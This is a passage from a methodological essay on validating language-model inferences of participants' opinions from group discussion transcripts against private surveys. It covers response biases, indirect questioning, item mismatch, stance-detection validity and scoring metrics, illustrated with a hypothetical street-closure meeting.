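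Using a post-survey with no pre-survey removes these effects. It is the best choice when the model only has to infer what people think after the discussion. But it doesn't record anyone's starting view, so researchers can't measure change or compare the model with a baseline that copies the first answer. If the model has to infer starting views, a pre-survey is necessary, and giving it on arrival, with a few decoys, is probably better than giving it weeks ahead. People will remember their answers, but that matters little if the model won't be scored against a second survey.

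A researcher who wants to measure starting views, and also test the model on people who were not surveyed beforehand, can give the pre-survey to a random half of the groups. Each group should be assigned as a whole, because a resident who has seen the form can pass its wording on to neighbours in the group who have not. With 40 groups of four, this gives 160 people with a final rating but only 80 with a starting one, so the standard error of the model's average error on starting views is about 41 per cent larger than if all 160 had taken the pre-survey. Alternatively, every group could answer a random half of the pre-survey questions. Each resident then has a starting rating on some topics, and the other topics show how well the model does when people have not seen the question beforehand, although a question about parking may still get them thinking about other issues on their street.

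## Honesty in private answers and the gap from public talk

Even if the survey doesn't change Chen's view of the street closure, he may not write down what he thinks. Survey researchers usually worry about social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good instead of true ones. People also have other reasons for writing a number that seems wrong, and a confidential form addresses only some of them.

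### Four ways to arrive at a 7

Suppose Chen praised the closure at the meeting and then privately rated his support at 7. Any of these could explain it:

- He would honestly say 3, but he thinks whoever reads the form would find a 3 selfish. This is social desirability bias.
- He likes to think of himself as someone who would give up his parking space for the neighbourhood's children, and has talked himself into believing it. He will find out in the first week of the closure that he hates it. This is self-deception.
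- He would honestly say 5, but he expects the organiser to average the forms and wants to cancel out Ben's low number. This is strategic answering.
- His neighbours' enthusiasm has won him over, perhaps only because he likes them, and he now supports the closure at 7. This is conformity that has become sincere.

A model that infers 7 from Chen's praise is clearly right only if his neighbours persuaded him. Confidentiality should reduce social desirability bias, but it can't do much about self-deception, because Chen always knows what he wrote. It may even encourage strategic answers, since nobody can reproach him for exaggerating. If he has sincerely conformed, the post-survey is accurate about his view after the discussion and needs no correction.

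Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, prefer the broader term "sensitivity bias", which also covers fear of punishment. They argue that it occurs only when a person has an audience in mind, thinks that audience could work out the answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. All four conditions could hold for Chen, whose landlord is organising the meeting and favours the closure. A confidential form is meant to remove the second condition, but it works only if Chen believes that his landlord won't find out what he wrote. Blair and colleagues also count the respondent himself as a possible audience, which is how their theory accounts for self-deception.

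### Why people say one thing and write another

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure. In his account, someone deciding what to say in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the audience's reaction and the discomfort of not speaking their mind. Chen's comment alone may hardly affect whether the street closes, while his landlord's reaction could affect him for years. Chen's praise also makes it harder for the next person with doubts to speak up, so a meeting can sound unanimous when half the people there have reservations.

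In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing several of Asch's confederates give the same wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. When participants heard the others but wrote their own answers privately, they went along much less often.

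The drop shows how much of the conformity was only public. Some remained in private, which fits what participants told Asch afterwards. Some had known all along that the group was wrong, while others had come to doubt their own eyes. A private survey after a street meeting should similarly leave out much of what people said just to go along with the group, but still capture whatever the group persuaded them of. The proportions may differ, because residents discussing their own street have more at stake than strangers comparing lines, and their question has no correct answer.

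### How much privacy helps, and on which topics

Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from someone else, and they edit more when they have something embarrassing to report.

People tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly without an interviewer. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites Tourangeau and Yan's estimate from seven studies that people reported illicit drug use more often, by a median factor of 1.3, when they filled in the questionnaire themselves. If 10 in 100 people would admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13 would admit it on a form.

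Gnambs and Kaspar compared paper surveys with computer surveys, using 460 results from 125,672 people in total. People admitted to more undesirable behaviour on a computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when they answered individually. This is a reason to have residents answer on their own phones, away from their neighbours, rather than seated with their groups as in a deliberative poll.

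These studies treat more admissions as more honesty. That is reasonable for drug use, which few people would falsely admit to, but it works less well for the street closure. The embarrassing answer may be a 2 among cyclists and a 9 among shopkeepers, so the errors could cancel out in the group's average.

Blair and colleagues estimated the size of the bias by topic. They collected 264 experiments that hid each person's answer with an indirect method, explained below, and compared the results with those from direct questions.

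| Topic | Average bias in direct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 14 too high |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 8 too low |
| Selling one's vote or receiving campaign gifts | 8 too low |
| Having voted | 7 too high, but possibly zero |
| Racial prejudice | 4 too high, but possibly zero |
| Religious prejudice | 1 too low, but possibly zero |

The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. They can rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points on most topics, but the indirect method is too imprecise to rule out smaller ones. Giving an opinion on closing a street carries none of the dangers of criticising a dictator, so the average bias in those answers is probably small too.

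Average bias can be small even when many of the people with something to hide answer falsely. Suppose 20 in 100 voters took money from a party and only 12 admit it. The bias is only 8 points because the other 80 voters had no reason to lie, but 40 per cent of those who took money gave a false answer. Blair and colleagues cite an earlier finding that between 30 and 70 per cent of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their drug use. At the street meeting, a mediator most needs to read the few residents in Chen's position correctly, so a low average bias across all residents is only modestly reassuring.

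### Indirect questions

The usual remedies for dishonest answers prevent anyone from knowing what a particular person said. This protects respondents, but it also removes the individual records needed to check a model's inferences.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group might see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report how many are true of them, without saying which. The other group sees the same four plus "I want the street to stay open". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 per cent of people want the street to stay open. But if Ben, in the second group, answers 3, the researchers can't tell whether the street statement is one of his three. They would learn his view only if he answered 0 or 5, and half of the residents never see the statement.

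List experiments also need very large samples. Blair and colleagues calculate that the estimates typically have about 14 times the variance of those from a direct question, so matching the precision of 2,000 direct answers takes about 28,000 people. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

A forced-response design uses chance differently. Each resident secretly rolls a die before answering the question "Do you want the street to stay open?" On a 1 they must say yes, on a 6 they must say no, and on anything else they tell the truth. Suppose 600 residents take part and 180 of them (30 per cent) want the street to stay open.

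| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it open | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Does not | 70 | 350 | 420 |
| Total | 220 | 380 | 600 |

The researchers see only the bottom row. They know that about 100 of the 220 yeses came from people who rolled a 1. The other 120 came from the roughly 400 people who answered truthfully, and 120/400 gives the 30 per cent. But the probability that any one person who said yes wants the street open is only 150/220, or 0.68. Anyone who scored a model against these answers would be using a wrong answer for one person in six.

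Researchers can still estimate a model's average accuracy from the answers. A model that is right about everyone would match 500 of the 600 answers, or 83 per cent. One that always guesses "no", and is right about 70 per cent of people, would match 380, or 63 per cent. Since the odds of the die are known, researchers can correct the match rate by subtracting 1/6 and dividing by 2/3, which turns 83 per cent into 100 and 63 into 70. The division also makes the random error in the estimate one and a half times as large, and the method fails if people ignore the die, as some do when the roll requires them to say yes to something embarrassing. Even when everyone follows the rules, the method can't show whether a model is right about a particular resident, such as Ben.

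Neither method helps with self-deception. If Chen has persuaded himself that he supports the closure, he will honestly count the statements or follow the die roll and still give the wrong impression.

### Public and private opinion in the DEBATE benchmark

The DEBATE benchmark comes close to directly measuring the gap between talk and private answers, because Chuang and colleagues collected public posts as well as private ratings. A language model rated each person's three posts on the same six-point scale as the private ratings, from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree".

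The table shows results from groups that Chuang and colleagues held back for testing. The first two columns of numbers give the change in the standard deviation (spread) of opinion within a group, so a negative number means members moved closer together. The last two give the average distance between a simulated person's opinion and the real person's. "Trained" models had learned from other groups' discussions.

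| | Change in spread, public | Change in spread, private | Error, public | Error, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.085 | −0.096 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.179 | −0.345 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | −0.106 | −0.062 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.326 | −0.579 | 1.61 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | −0.145 | −0.080 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.348 | −0.476 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
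| Mistral-7B, trained | −0.118 | −0.222 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

People's posts and private ratings converged by about the same small amount. If people had conceded in public while keeping their views in private, their posts would have converged more. The untrained models converged too much in both, and more in private, the opposite of what preference falsification would produce.

Chuang and colleagues also fitted a model to the human data in which each new opinion is a weighted average of a person's previous opinion and their first partner's public one. The partner's weight was about 14 per cent per step for posts and 8 per cent for private ratings. That gap exaggerates any greater tendency to shift in public, because the model updates posts twice and private ratings three times. The partner's total influence is roughly 27 per cent for posts and 21 per cent for private ratings. Random errors in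 rating the posts could account for some of the remaining difference, because they would also make someone's later posts look closer to the middle.

So there is little sign of a large gap between private answers and public talk at the group level. That isn't very surprising, because the participants were strangers who knew one another only by avatars and pseudonyms, and nobody in the discussion had power over them, as a landlord might. Some topics were sensitive, such as whether abortion can be justified, but participants didn't have to live near the people they disagreed with.

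Group averages could also hide gaps between public and private views, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers could measure the gap directly by subtracting each person's final private rating from the rating of their last post. Some of the difference would come from errors by the language model that rated the posts, which agreed with human labels about 90 per cent of the time, and some from people who hold strong views but write mildly. Participants also explained their final private rating in their own words, so researchers could have the same model rate that explanation and compare it with the post. If the model rated someone's post 5 and their private explanation 2, the gap couldn't be the result of comparing a number with a piece of text. Chuang and colleagues have released the dataset, so this study should be fairly easy to run.

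Chuang and colleagues suggest that dialogue constrains private opinion only indirectly. If so, models should match private ratings less closely than public ones, but the results are mixed. The trained Llama model reproduced people's patterns of movement between ratings less well in private than in public. However, its average error was lower in private, while Qwen's was higher and Mistral's was about the same. These errors neither confirm nor refute the idea, partly because the models could do quite well by staying near each person's initial private rating. All three models are also small, so their errors are a poor guide to what the best current systems could do.

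### When agreement pays

A private answer can also misrepresent a person's preferences because of how it will be used. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities. The reported total was 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. In each of three rounds, every member privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it with the others for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final answers.

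Participants knew that the researchers would rank groups by how closely their final answers agreed, and that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the payout. They had to pass a comprehension check on this rule before starting. The rule gave people a reason to report similar answers even if they disagreed.

Suppose Ana wants 60 per cent to go to an ocean charity, her two partners want 20 per cent, and the other groups average 10 per cent. If she answers honestly, her group's average is 33 per cent, or 23 points above the other groups. If she writes 20 like her partners, the average is only 10 points above, but three identical answers put the group at the top of the ranking. If that triples the group's weight, its effect on the payout rises from 23 to 3 × 10 = 30, so Ana sends more money to the charity by writing 20 instead of 60.

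The final answers are consistent with this incentive. In the larger of the two experiments, average agreement among groups that talked without an AI facilitator rose from 52 to 81 on a scale from 0 to 100. The median afterwards was 100, so in at least half of these groups all three people privately wrote exactly the same split. By contrast, disagreement in the DEBATE groups barely shrank in a session of up to half an hour. Charity budgets are probably easier to compromise on than abortion, and some people may have felt bound by what the group had agreed. But three people are unlikely to independently prefer exactly the same percentages for three charities.

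Parisi and colleagues describe the strategic incentives as limited, since everyone had the same information about the charities and many groups largely agreed from the start. We can't tell from their design how many participants gave their own preference in the final answers rather than the split their group had agreed on. A model that inferred the agreed split from the chat would score almost perfectly against those answers, even if it had not identified what each person wanted. The first answers are better ground truth for individual preferences, because the other participants never saw them and they had no direct effect on the payout.

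The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where some of the money went. The average final share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with a facilitator that looked for problems such as premature consensus, and 3.8 points lower with one that mainly summarised. These results come from an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so the largest shift may overstate the typical effect. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators tended to repeat participants' proposals, including unusual ones, which then became reference points for the rest of the group. The final answers can't show whether the facilitators changed what people wanted or only what they settled for.

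Researchers who want honest preferences from a task like this could divide the money according to one randomly chosen person's private answer, with no bonus for agreement. Ana would then have no reason to write anything but 60, because her answer would count only if she were picked, and then it would decide the division. Researchers could also keep the original rule and separately ask each person how they would divide the money if the choice were theirs alone.

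### Whether people believe the form is confidential

Confidentiality makes people more honest only if they believe in it. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an experiment in which people's answers on a computer depended on whether they believed a human was observing them, whether or not anyone was. Blair and colleagues found that respondents to a large African survey had widely different beliefs about who had commissioned it. Some residents may likewise assume that the council will read their forms, even if the first page says otherwise.

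Participants have some reason to doubt that their answers will stay private. To check a model's inference about Ben, researchers must be able to link his form to what he said, so they can promise him confidentiality but not anonymity. In a small group, other participants may also be able to work out his answer from the average. If the organiser announces that average support before the meeting was 5.25, and Ana, Chen and Dia tell each other that they wrote 9, 6 and 4, they can calculate that Ben wrote 2 (4 × 5.25 − 19). Researchers should avoid publishing averages for groups this small, and someone from outside the street should hold the list that links names to forms.

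An AI that guesses people's answers weakens the promise in a new way. Nobody has to see Ben's form if a model can work out from the meeting what he probably wrote. On Blair and colleagues' theory, it is enough for him to think that someone could infer his answer approximately. Telling residents that a model will try to guess their answers, and that researchers will score it, could affect the results in several ways:

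- Chen might say less at the meeting and still write an honest 3. The ground truth would be fine, but the model would score worse than it would at an ordinary meeting.
- He might expect his landlord to see the model's guess, and write 7 so that the form matches his public praise. The model's score would rise because the ground truth had become less accurate.
- He might treat it as a game and write something surprising to beat the machine.

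The evidence on how people react to such guesses is indirect. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a language model had drawn about them from their chat histories. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot company using them. If residents feel the same way, they may care less about whether a model guesses their answers than about who sees the guesses. But these users had already had their conversations, mostly without expecting anyone to analyse them, so the study can't show whether they would have been more guarded if they had known.

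An experiment could test this. All participants should know that a model will read the transcript, since they can't properly consent otherwise. Researchers could tell a random half of the groups that only the research team will see the model's guesses, and tell the other half that the meeting's organiser will see them too. Both statements must be true. If people in the second half say less, or write private answers closer to what they said aloud, the audience for the guesses has affected their candour. A higher model score in that half would then be a warning sign that the private answers are less candid.

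A simpler precaution for any study is to end the form with the question "Who do you think will see your answers?" If Chen replies that his landlord will, researchers should be wary of treating his 7 as his true preference.

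## When the survey and the conversation are about different things

Even if Ben answers a survey honestly, consistently and on the right evening, his answer can be the wrong one to check a model against. This happens, for example, when the residents discussed a Sunday trial but the survey question was about a permanent closure. The problem is item mismatch, a difference between what a survey item is about and what the conversation gives evidence about. It takes at least five forms.

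| Mismatch | Example from the street meeting |
|---|---|
| The topic never came up | The survey asks about parking permits, but nobody mentions them. |
| The person never spoke on it | The others argue about bollards while Dia says nothing. |
| The item is general and the talk is specific | The item asks about "less traffic in the neighbourhood", but Chen talks only about the bollard outside his front door. |
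| The group changed the proposal | The item is about a permanent closure, but by nine o'clock everyone is discussing Sundays. |
| The item asks for a position and the model infers a stake | The item asks how far Dia supports the closure, but the model infers how much she would lose from it. |

If the topic never came up or the person never spoke, the transcript has little or no direct evidence. In the other three cases, it may have plenty of evidence about a different question from the one in the survey, so a model can read the transcript correctly and still score poorly.

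A model can sometimes guess correctly without direct evidence. *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models predicted Twitter users' views on a subject from posts that never mentioned it, about as well as from posts that did. The models may have picked up related keywords or deeper characteristics of the user. Such guesses could be useful to a mediator, but if a test includes many items without direct evidence, a good score may mostly measure how well the model predicts what shopkeepers like Ben tend to think.

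### The Shaping Our Future study

Shaping Our Future, a 2021 online deliberation with 38 American colleges and universities, shows how little a transcript may contain about each person. Goyal and colleagues linked the transcripts of 617 people in 116 groups to their surveys. Sixty groups discussed political reform, and 56 discussed climate and the economy. Only eight survey questions matched the agenda, including whether to elect the president by national popular vote and whether to give every adult $1,000 a month. Goyal and colleagues left out the questions on related issues.

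On average, 28.4 per cent of a group said nothing about a given agenda item. The 6,232 coded statements average about 13.5 per group for each item, which is fewer than two from each person who spoke if everyone attended both sessions. The platform also limited each turn to 45 seconds, so a model would often have to use one or two short statements to place someone on a scale from 0 to 10.

Readers also disagreed about what the statements meant. Four graduate students labelled 40 of them as opposing the proposal, supporting it or somewhere in between. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.558, and all four gave the same label to only 15 statements. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the language model that coded the full set was at least as close as one of the students to the average of the other three. This supports using the model to average over many statements. It offers much weaker support for using the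 model to interpret one ambiguous remark, because the other raters may not know what the speaker meant either.

Averaged over a group, the statements did relate to changes in opinion. When a group's statements were one point more supportive on the 0-to-2 coding scale, its average opinion moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on the survey's 0-to-10 scale, after adjustment for starting opinions and other differences. Among people who had said nothing on the item, the corresponding shift was 1.19 points. What Dia's neighbours said might therefore give a model some idea of which way her opinion moved.

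But that estimate would apply to silent people in general, since the analysis used group averages. The study also had no control group, and the briefing materials could have influenced both what people said and how their opinions changed.

The two Meta forums were much larger, with thousands of recorded participants, but even less suitable for testing inferences about individuals. The agenda for the 2022 forum had 11 items, such as whether virtual spaces should have visible or invisible moderators, while the survey had 71 opinion questions. Goyal and colleagues could not cleanly match transcripts to survey questions in either forum, so they used both only to study overall changes in opinion.

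### General questions and specific remarks

Psychologists met a similar problem when they tried to predict behaviour from attitudes. General attitudes, such as how someone feels about religion, predicted single acts poorly. The handbook chapter *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) explains this with the principle of compatibility, which requires both measures to involve the same action, target, context and time. In eight studies that varied only how well the measures matched, behaviour correlated at 0.54 with attitudes towards that specific behaviour and at 0.13 with general attitudes.

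Talking is a different kind of behaviour from those in the studies, so the figures may not apply to a meeting. The four elements are still a useful checklist. "Do you support less traffic in the neighbourhood?" differs from "Should the council put bollards at the north end on weekday mornings from May?" in all four. Chen could strongly favour the first and oppose the second without contradicting himself.

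A general survey item can work if the conversation covers enough related topics. The same chapter describes a study in which general religious attitudes correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total across 100 religious behaviours, although they predicted individual behaviours poorly. A model can reasonably infer Chen's view of traffic in general if he talks for two hours about speeding, buses, cycle lanes and the school run, but not if he talks only about one bollard.

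A survey item that matches the discussion at first can also stop matching it when the group changes the proposal. This is hard to avoid in a residents' meeting, which is often held to find a version that more people can accept. By then the pre-survey has already fixed the wording. Repeating the item after the discussion keeps the two answers comparable, but it asks about a plan that the group has dropped.

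### Stance detection compared with surveys

Stance detection means labelling a text as for or against something, either by hand or with software. Researchers usually check the software against human labels. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, instead compared human labels with the writers' own survey answers. They linked 1,129 Americans' answers about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines to their Twitter accounts, and five of the researchers labelled 1,372 tweets from those accounts.

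People who supported masks or vaccines in the survey, or opposed Trump, almost always received the matching label. People with the opposite views were mislabelled more often. Excluding neutral survey answers, around 30 per cent of people labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given an "anti" answer in the survey, and around 25 per cent of those labelled anti-Trump had supported him.

The sampling makes these errors look more frequent than they would be among all the respondents. Joseph and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people with each view, but in the full survey 43 per cent were pro-vaccine and 14 per cent anti-vaccine. If the annotators recognised nearly every supporter, an error rate of 30 per cent implies that they mistook about 43 per cent of the opponents for supporters. With the full survey's proportions, only about 12 per cent of the people they labelled as pro-vaccine would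 have been opponents. This calculation is rough, but the share of opponents mistaken for supporters is the more worrying figure for a mediator, who has to notice the few people who disagree.

The annotators did worst on people whose survey answers counted as neutral, identifying almost none of them. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tweet once they have made up their minds, whereas a survey also reaches them while they are still deciding. The way they sorted the survey answers probably contributed too, because the neutral group included people who were "somewhat unlikely" to get vaccinated and people who disapproved, but not strongly, of all four lockdown measures in the survey. An annotator who labelled any of these people as opposed would have been marked wrong, even though they were opposed in the ordinary sense of the word.

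Some people also changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, especially about vaccines. But changes of mind can't explain all of the disagreement, because at every time gap, two survey answers from the same person agreed substantially more often than a survey answer and a tweet did. Each label was also based on a single tweet, which is less than a model would usually have from a speaker at a meeting.

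Several later studies used other standards. Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, tested language models on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. For members of Congress, they assumed that each tweet favoured the candidate from the writer's own party and opposed the other one. For ordinary users, they used hand-coded scores. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used a language model to turn social media accounts into survey-like data and found that its labels tended to agree with those of human raters. Neither check shows whether the writers would have agreed with the labels. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on single messages and calls for large datasets that label the writers' views. Group discussions with private surveys could supply some of that data.

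### The same answer with different stakes

About 6 per cent of the lockdown tweets that Joseph and colleagues labelled mentioned homeschooling, and most of these came from exhausted parents. Many of these parents also supported lockdowns as a health measure, so their tweets were good evidence of how hard lockdowns were for them but not of whether they wanted lockdowns to end.

The same thing can happen at the street meeting. Suppose Dia repairs cars in a garage behind her house, and the closure would put her out of business. She also thinks it would make the street much safer for her children, and after weighing the two she rates her support at 4. Her neighbour Eli also rates his support at 4, because he would find it mildly annoying to have to park round the corner.

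Dia says nothing, but Ana mentions that closing the street would put Dia's garage out of business, and Eli complains about the walk. A model correctly infers harm of 9 out of 10 for Dia and 2 for Eli. If the researchers have only the support item and treat harm as the opposite of support, those inferences become support of 1 and 8, which are off by 3 and 4 because both neighbours reported support of 4. A model that inferred support of 4 for both would get a perfect score, but a mediator who relied on it would not know that Dia would lose her livelihood if the street closed.

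Even a study designed to follow preferences through a group decision can miss stakes. *Research Methods for Group Recommender Systems* (Delic, Neidhardt and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 200 students in 55 groups. Each group imagined that its university would pay for a trip to a conference in one of ten European cities, with a free weekend afterwards, and agreed on a first and second choice. Beforehand, the students privately ranked the cities, except those in Vienna, who rated them instead. Afterwards, the students reported how satisfied they were with the group's choice, among other things, but did not rank the cities again.

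More than two-thirds of the students whose favourite city lost were still satisfied. Some may have come to prefer the winner during the discussion, some may have had it as a close second from the start, and others may not have minded much where they went. The rankings can't separate these cases, and satisfaction with the outcome doesn't show what someone gave up to reach it.

In Vienna only, two observers in each of the eight groups also rated how willing each member was to give up their preferred option, from 1 (very unwilling) to 5 (very willing). The group sizes imply a total of 27 people. This is the closest the study came to measuring stakes, but the observers inferred these ratings from the discussion, as a model would. A student who gave way quickly might not have cared, or might have cared a lot but hated arguing.

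Even if a model's ratings matched the observers', both could still be wrong about the student. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compared personality ratings from language models, Facebook friends and the users themselves. On conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' own. The Vienna ratings would be more useful if the students had also privately rated how much they minded giving way.

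### Asking how much people care

The simplest remedy is to add an importance question, like the one in the residents' survey. Another is to make people trade issues off against each other. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared both with ordinary support questions. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three ways of giving their views on ten policies:

- a scale from strong opposition to strong support
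- the same scale, followed by a question about how personally important the issue was
- a budget of 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, where one vote on a policy costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9 (a method called quadratic voting)

The researchers then compared people's answers with what they did. Participants could give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration, and four months later some of them could write to their senators about abortion or the minimum wage. All three methods helped to predict who would act. On the four follow-up outcomes, the link between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with the voting budget as with the plain scale. Importance questions strengthened the link by at most 50 per cent, and this gain was not statistically significant on any outcome. The follow-up was too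 small to show clearly that the voting budget predicted behaviour better than the importance questions.

The voting budget also better identified the people who stood to gain from a policy. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for equal work on the plain scale, so the answers barely distinguished women from other respondents. Among people given the voting budget, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. The importance question showed some of this difference too, but less clearly.

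Participants had to watch a 90-second video explaining quadratic voting, and 6 per cent dropped out, compared with 1 per cent for the other methods. Cavaillé and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who buy the same number of votes may not care equally. Suppose Ana has few other worries and spends 49 credits on seven votes for the street closure. Dia spends 36 credits on six votes against it and her other 64 on eight votes against closing her children's school. Ana appears to care more about the street, but only because Dia is even more worried about the school.

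An ordinary importance rating has a similar weakness, since Ana's 8 may not mean the same as Dia's. Answers about concrete consequences are easier to compare. Residents could report how much income they would lose each month, how many minutes the closure would add to their daily journeys, and whether they could avoid these effects. These questions leave out some of what people care about, such as principle or attachment to the street. But if Dia writes that she would lose her whole income and Eli writes that he would walk three minutes further, a researcher can check whether the model identified the person with more to lose.

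Trade-off questions can also be about the proposal itself. Ben could say whether he would accept the closure if vans could enter until ten, or whether he would rather have a Sunday trial than a permanent scheme with deliveries. A mediator would learn more from his answers than from a second rating of the original plan.

### Matching the questions to the discussion

Agenda-matched items, as in Shaping Our Future, are the obvious starting point. They work best if participants answer them shortly before the discussion. Delic and colleagues noticed that students who completed the whole study in a single lecture compared their initial preferences with one another's, while those who took three weeks talked about their preferences in more general terms. However, the closer match also brings more of the reactivity described earlier.

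Researchers can allow for a change of proposal by asking about several versions in advance. Ben might rate a permanent closure at 2, a weekend closure at 5 and a Sunday trial at 8. He will then probably have rated something close to whichever version the group ends up discussing. The travel study avoided the problem by limiting the groups to ten cities, but residents would find a fixed list of options artificial.

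Items written after the discussion can match it more closely. While the residents have coffee, a researcher could read the notes and add two or three questions to the post-survey about the plan now on the table. Ben's answers would be the best ground truth for his view of the Sunday trial, though they can't show what he thought of that plan before the meeting. The researcher should not see the model's inferences before writing the questions, since they could end up asking about whatever the model noticed. They should also keep some of the original items, because questions based only on what people said aloud will miss whatever they kept to themselves.

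Free-text reasons can reveal a mismatch that a rating alone would not. If Ben adds "I couldn't get stock in on weekdays" to his 5, the researchers can see that he was rating the permanent closure and not the Sunday trial. They can also compare his reason with the model's account of his stake. But someone then has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, which brings back some of the subjectivity the survey was meant to avoid. People may also write only a few words. Conference notes on snurb.info describe researchers using language models to place open-ended answers of very different lengths on a five-point scale, and checking the results against human coding. It is safer to let Ben give the rating himself and use his comment to interpret it.

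A more structured option is to ask about reasons and preferences separately. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives the wording of one such survey, used with AI agents, which asks for agreement with a list of considerations and then a ranking of policy options. Residents could rate their agreement with "Shops here depend on van deliveries" and "Children should be able to play in the street", then rank a permanent closure, a Sunday closure and no change. A researcher could then tell whether a model had misunderstood Ben's concerns or had understood them but drawn the wrong conclusion about what he wanted.

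### Marking what a reader cannot infer

Even well-matched items will sometimes cover a view that nobody could infer from the transcript. Before any scoring, researchers can have several people read the transcript and mark "cannot be inferred" for each participant and item where it contains too little evidence. These readers must not see the private answers, because someone who knows that Dia wrote 4 may read mild doubt into her silence.

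The label would probably be used often. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a language model classified 798 Reddit posts about data centres by stance and found no stance in 57 per cent of them. In meetings, some people also don't speak at all.

"Cannot be inferred" also has to be a separate label from "neutral", because someone who says "I can see both sides" has revealed much more about their position than someone who only asks when the meeting ends. But annotators in Joseph and colleagues' study mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no sign of a view, and the middle code in Shaping Our Future covered statements that were neutral, unclear or mixed.

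Annotators will disagree about borderline cases, so it helps to record how confident they are. In Joseph and colleagues' study, the two annotators almost always agreed when both were very confident about a tweet. On the 61 per cent of lockdown tweets where neither was very confident, their agreement fell to an alpha of 0.40. A researcher could report a model's results separately for cases that annotators found clear, doubtful or impossible to judge.

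The impossible cases are worth keeping. A model may pick up clues that people miss, as the work on tweets that never mention the subject suggests, and checking this requires the private answers. These cases also show whether a model confidently assigns views to people who never expressed any. Confidence doesn't guarantee that human readers are correct either. Before comparing labels with survey answers, Joseph and colleagues removed every tweet on which either annotator was "not at all" confident, but the annotators still mistook many opponents of vaccines for supporters.

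## How to score a model against private answers

Suppose a model reads the transcript of the street meeting and infers, as numbers, how far each resident supports the closure and how much the outcome matters to them. The table shows its inferences beside the residents' private answers.

| Resident | Support before | Support after | Support, inferred | Importance | Importance, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
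| Ana | 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Chen | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Dia | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

### Error, order and confidence

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the inferences and the answers. Against the post-survey the model is off by 1, 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.75. Against the pre-survey it is off by 0, 4, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. Researchers should choose the survey before they see any scores, because choosing afterwards could halve the error without any change to the model.

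All three misses against the post-survey are too high. The signed errors average +0.75, which shows that the model tends to overestimate support. Researchers can correct a consistent bias once they have measured it on other groups. Here, subtracting 1 from every inference would leave only Chen's wrong and cut the mean absolute error to 0.25. But the signed average can't replace the absolute one, because a model that placed Ana 4 points too low and Dia 4 points too high would have an average signed error of zero across the two.

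Rank agreement shows whether the model can tell people apart. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The model scores a perfect 1 on support after the meeting. On importance, it orders only Ben and Dia correctly, so τ = (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Its average error on importance is 4.25, whereas guessing 6 for everyone would have given 2.5. Its importance ratings put the residents in the same order as its support ratings, so it may be treating enthusiasm as a sign of having a lot to lose. A mediator that relied on the importance ratings would be most concerned about Ana, even though the issue matters least to her.

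With only four people, some of this could be luck. A random order would be perfect one time in 24, and would score −0.67 or worse one time in six. Researchers therefore need many groups, and they should calculate τ within each group before averaging. If they pool everyone, a model can score well just by distinguishing a group that discussed a popular plan from one that discussed an unpopular plan.

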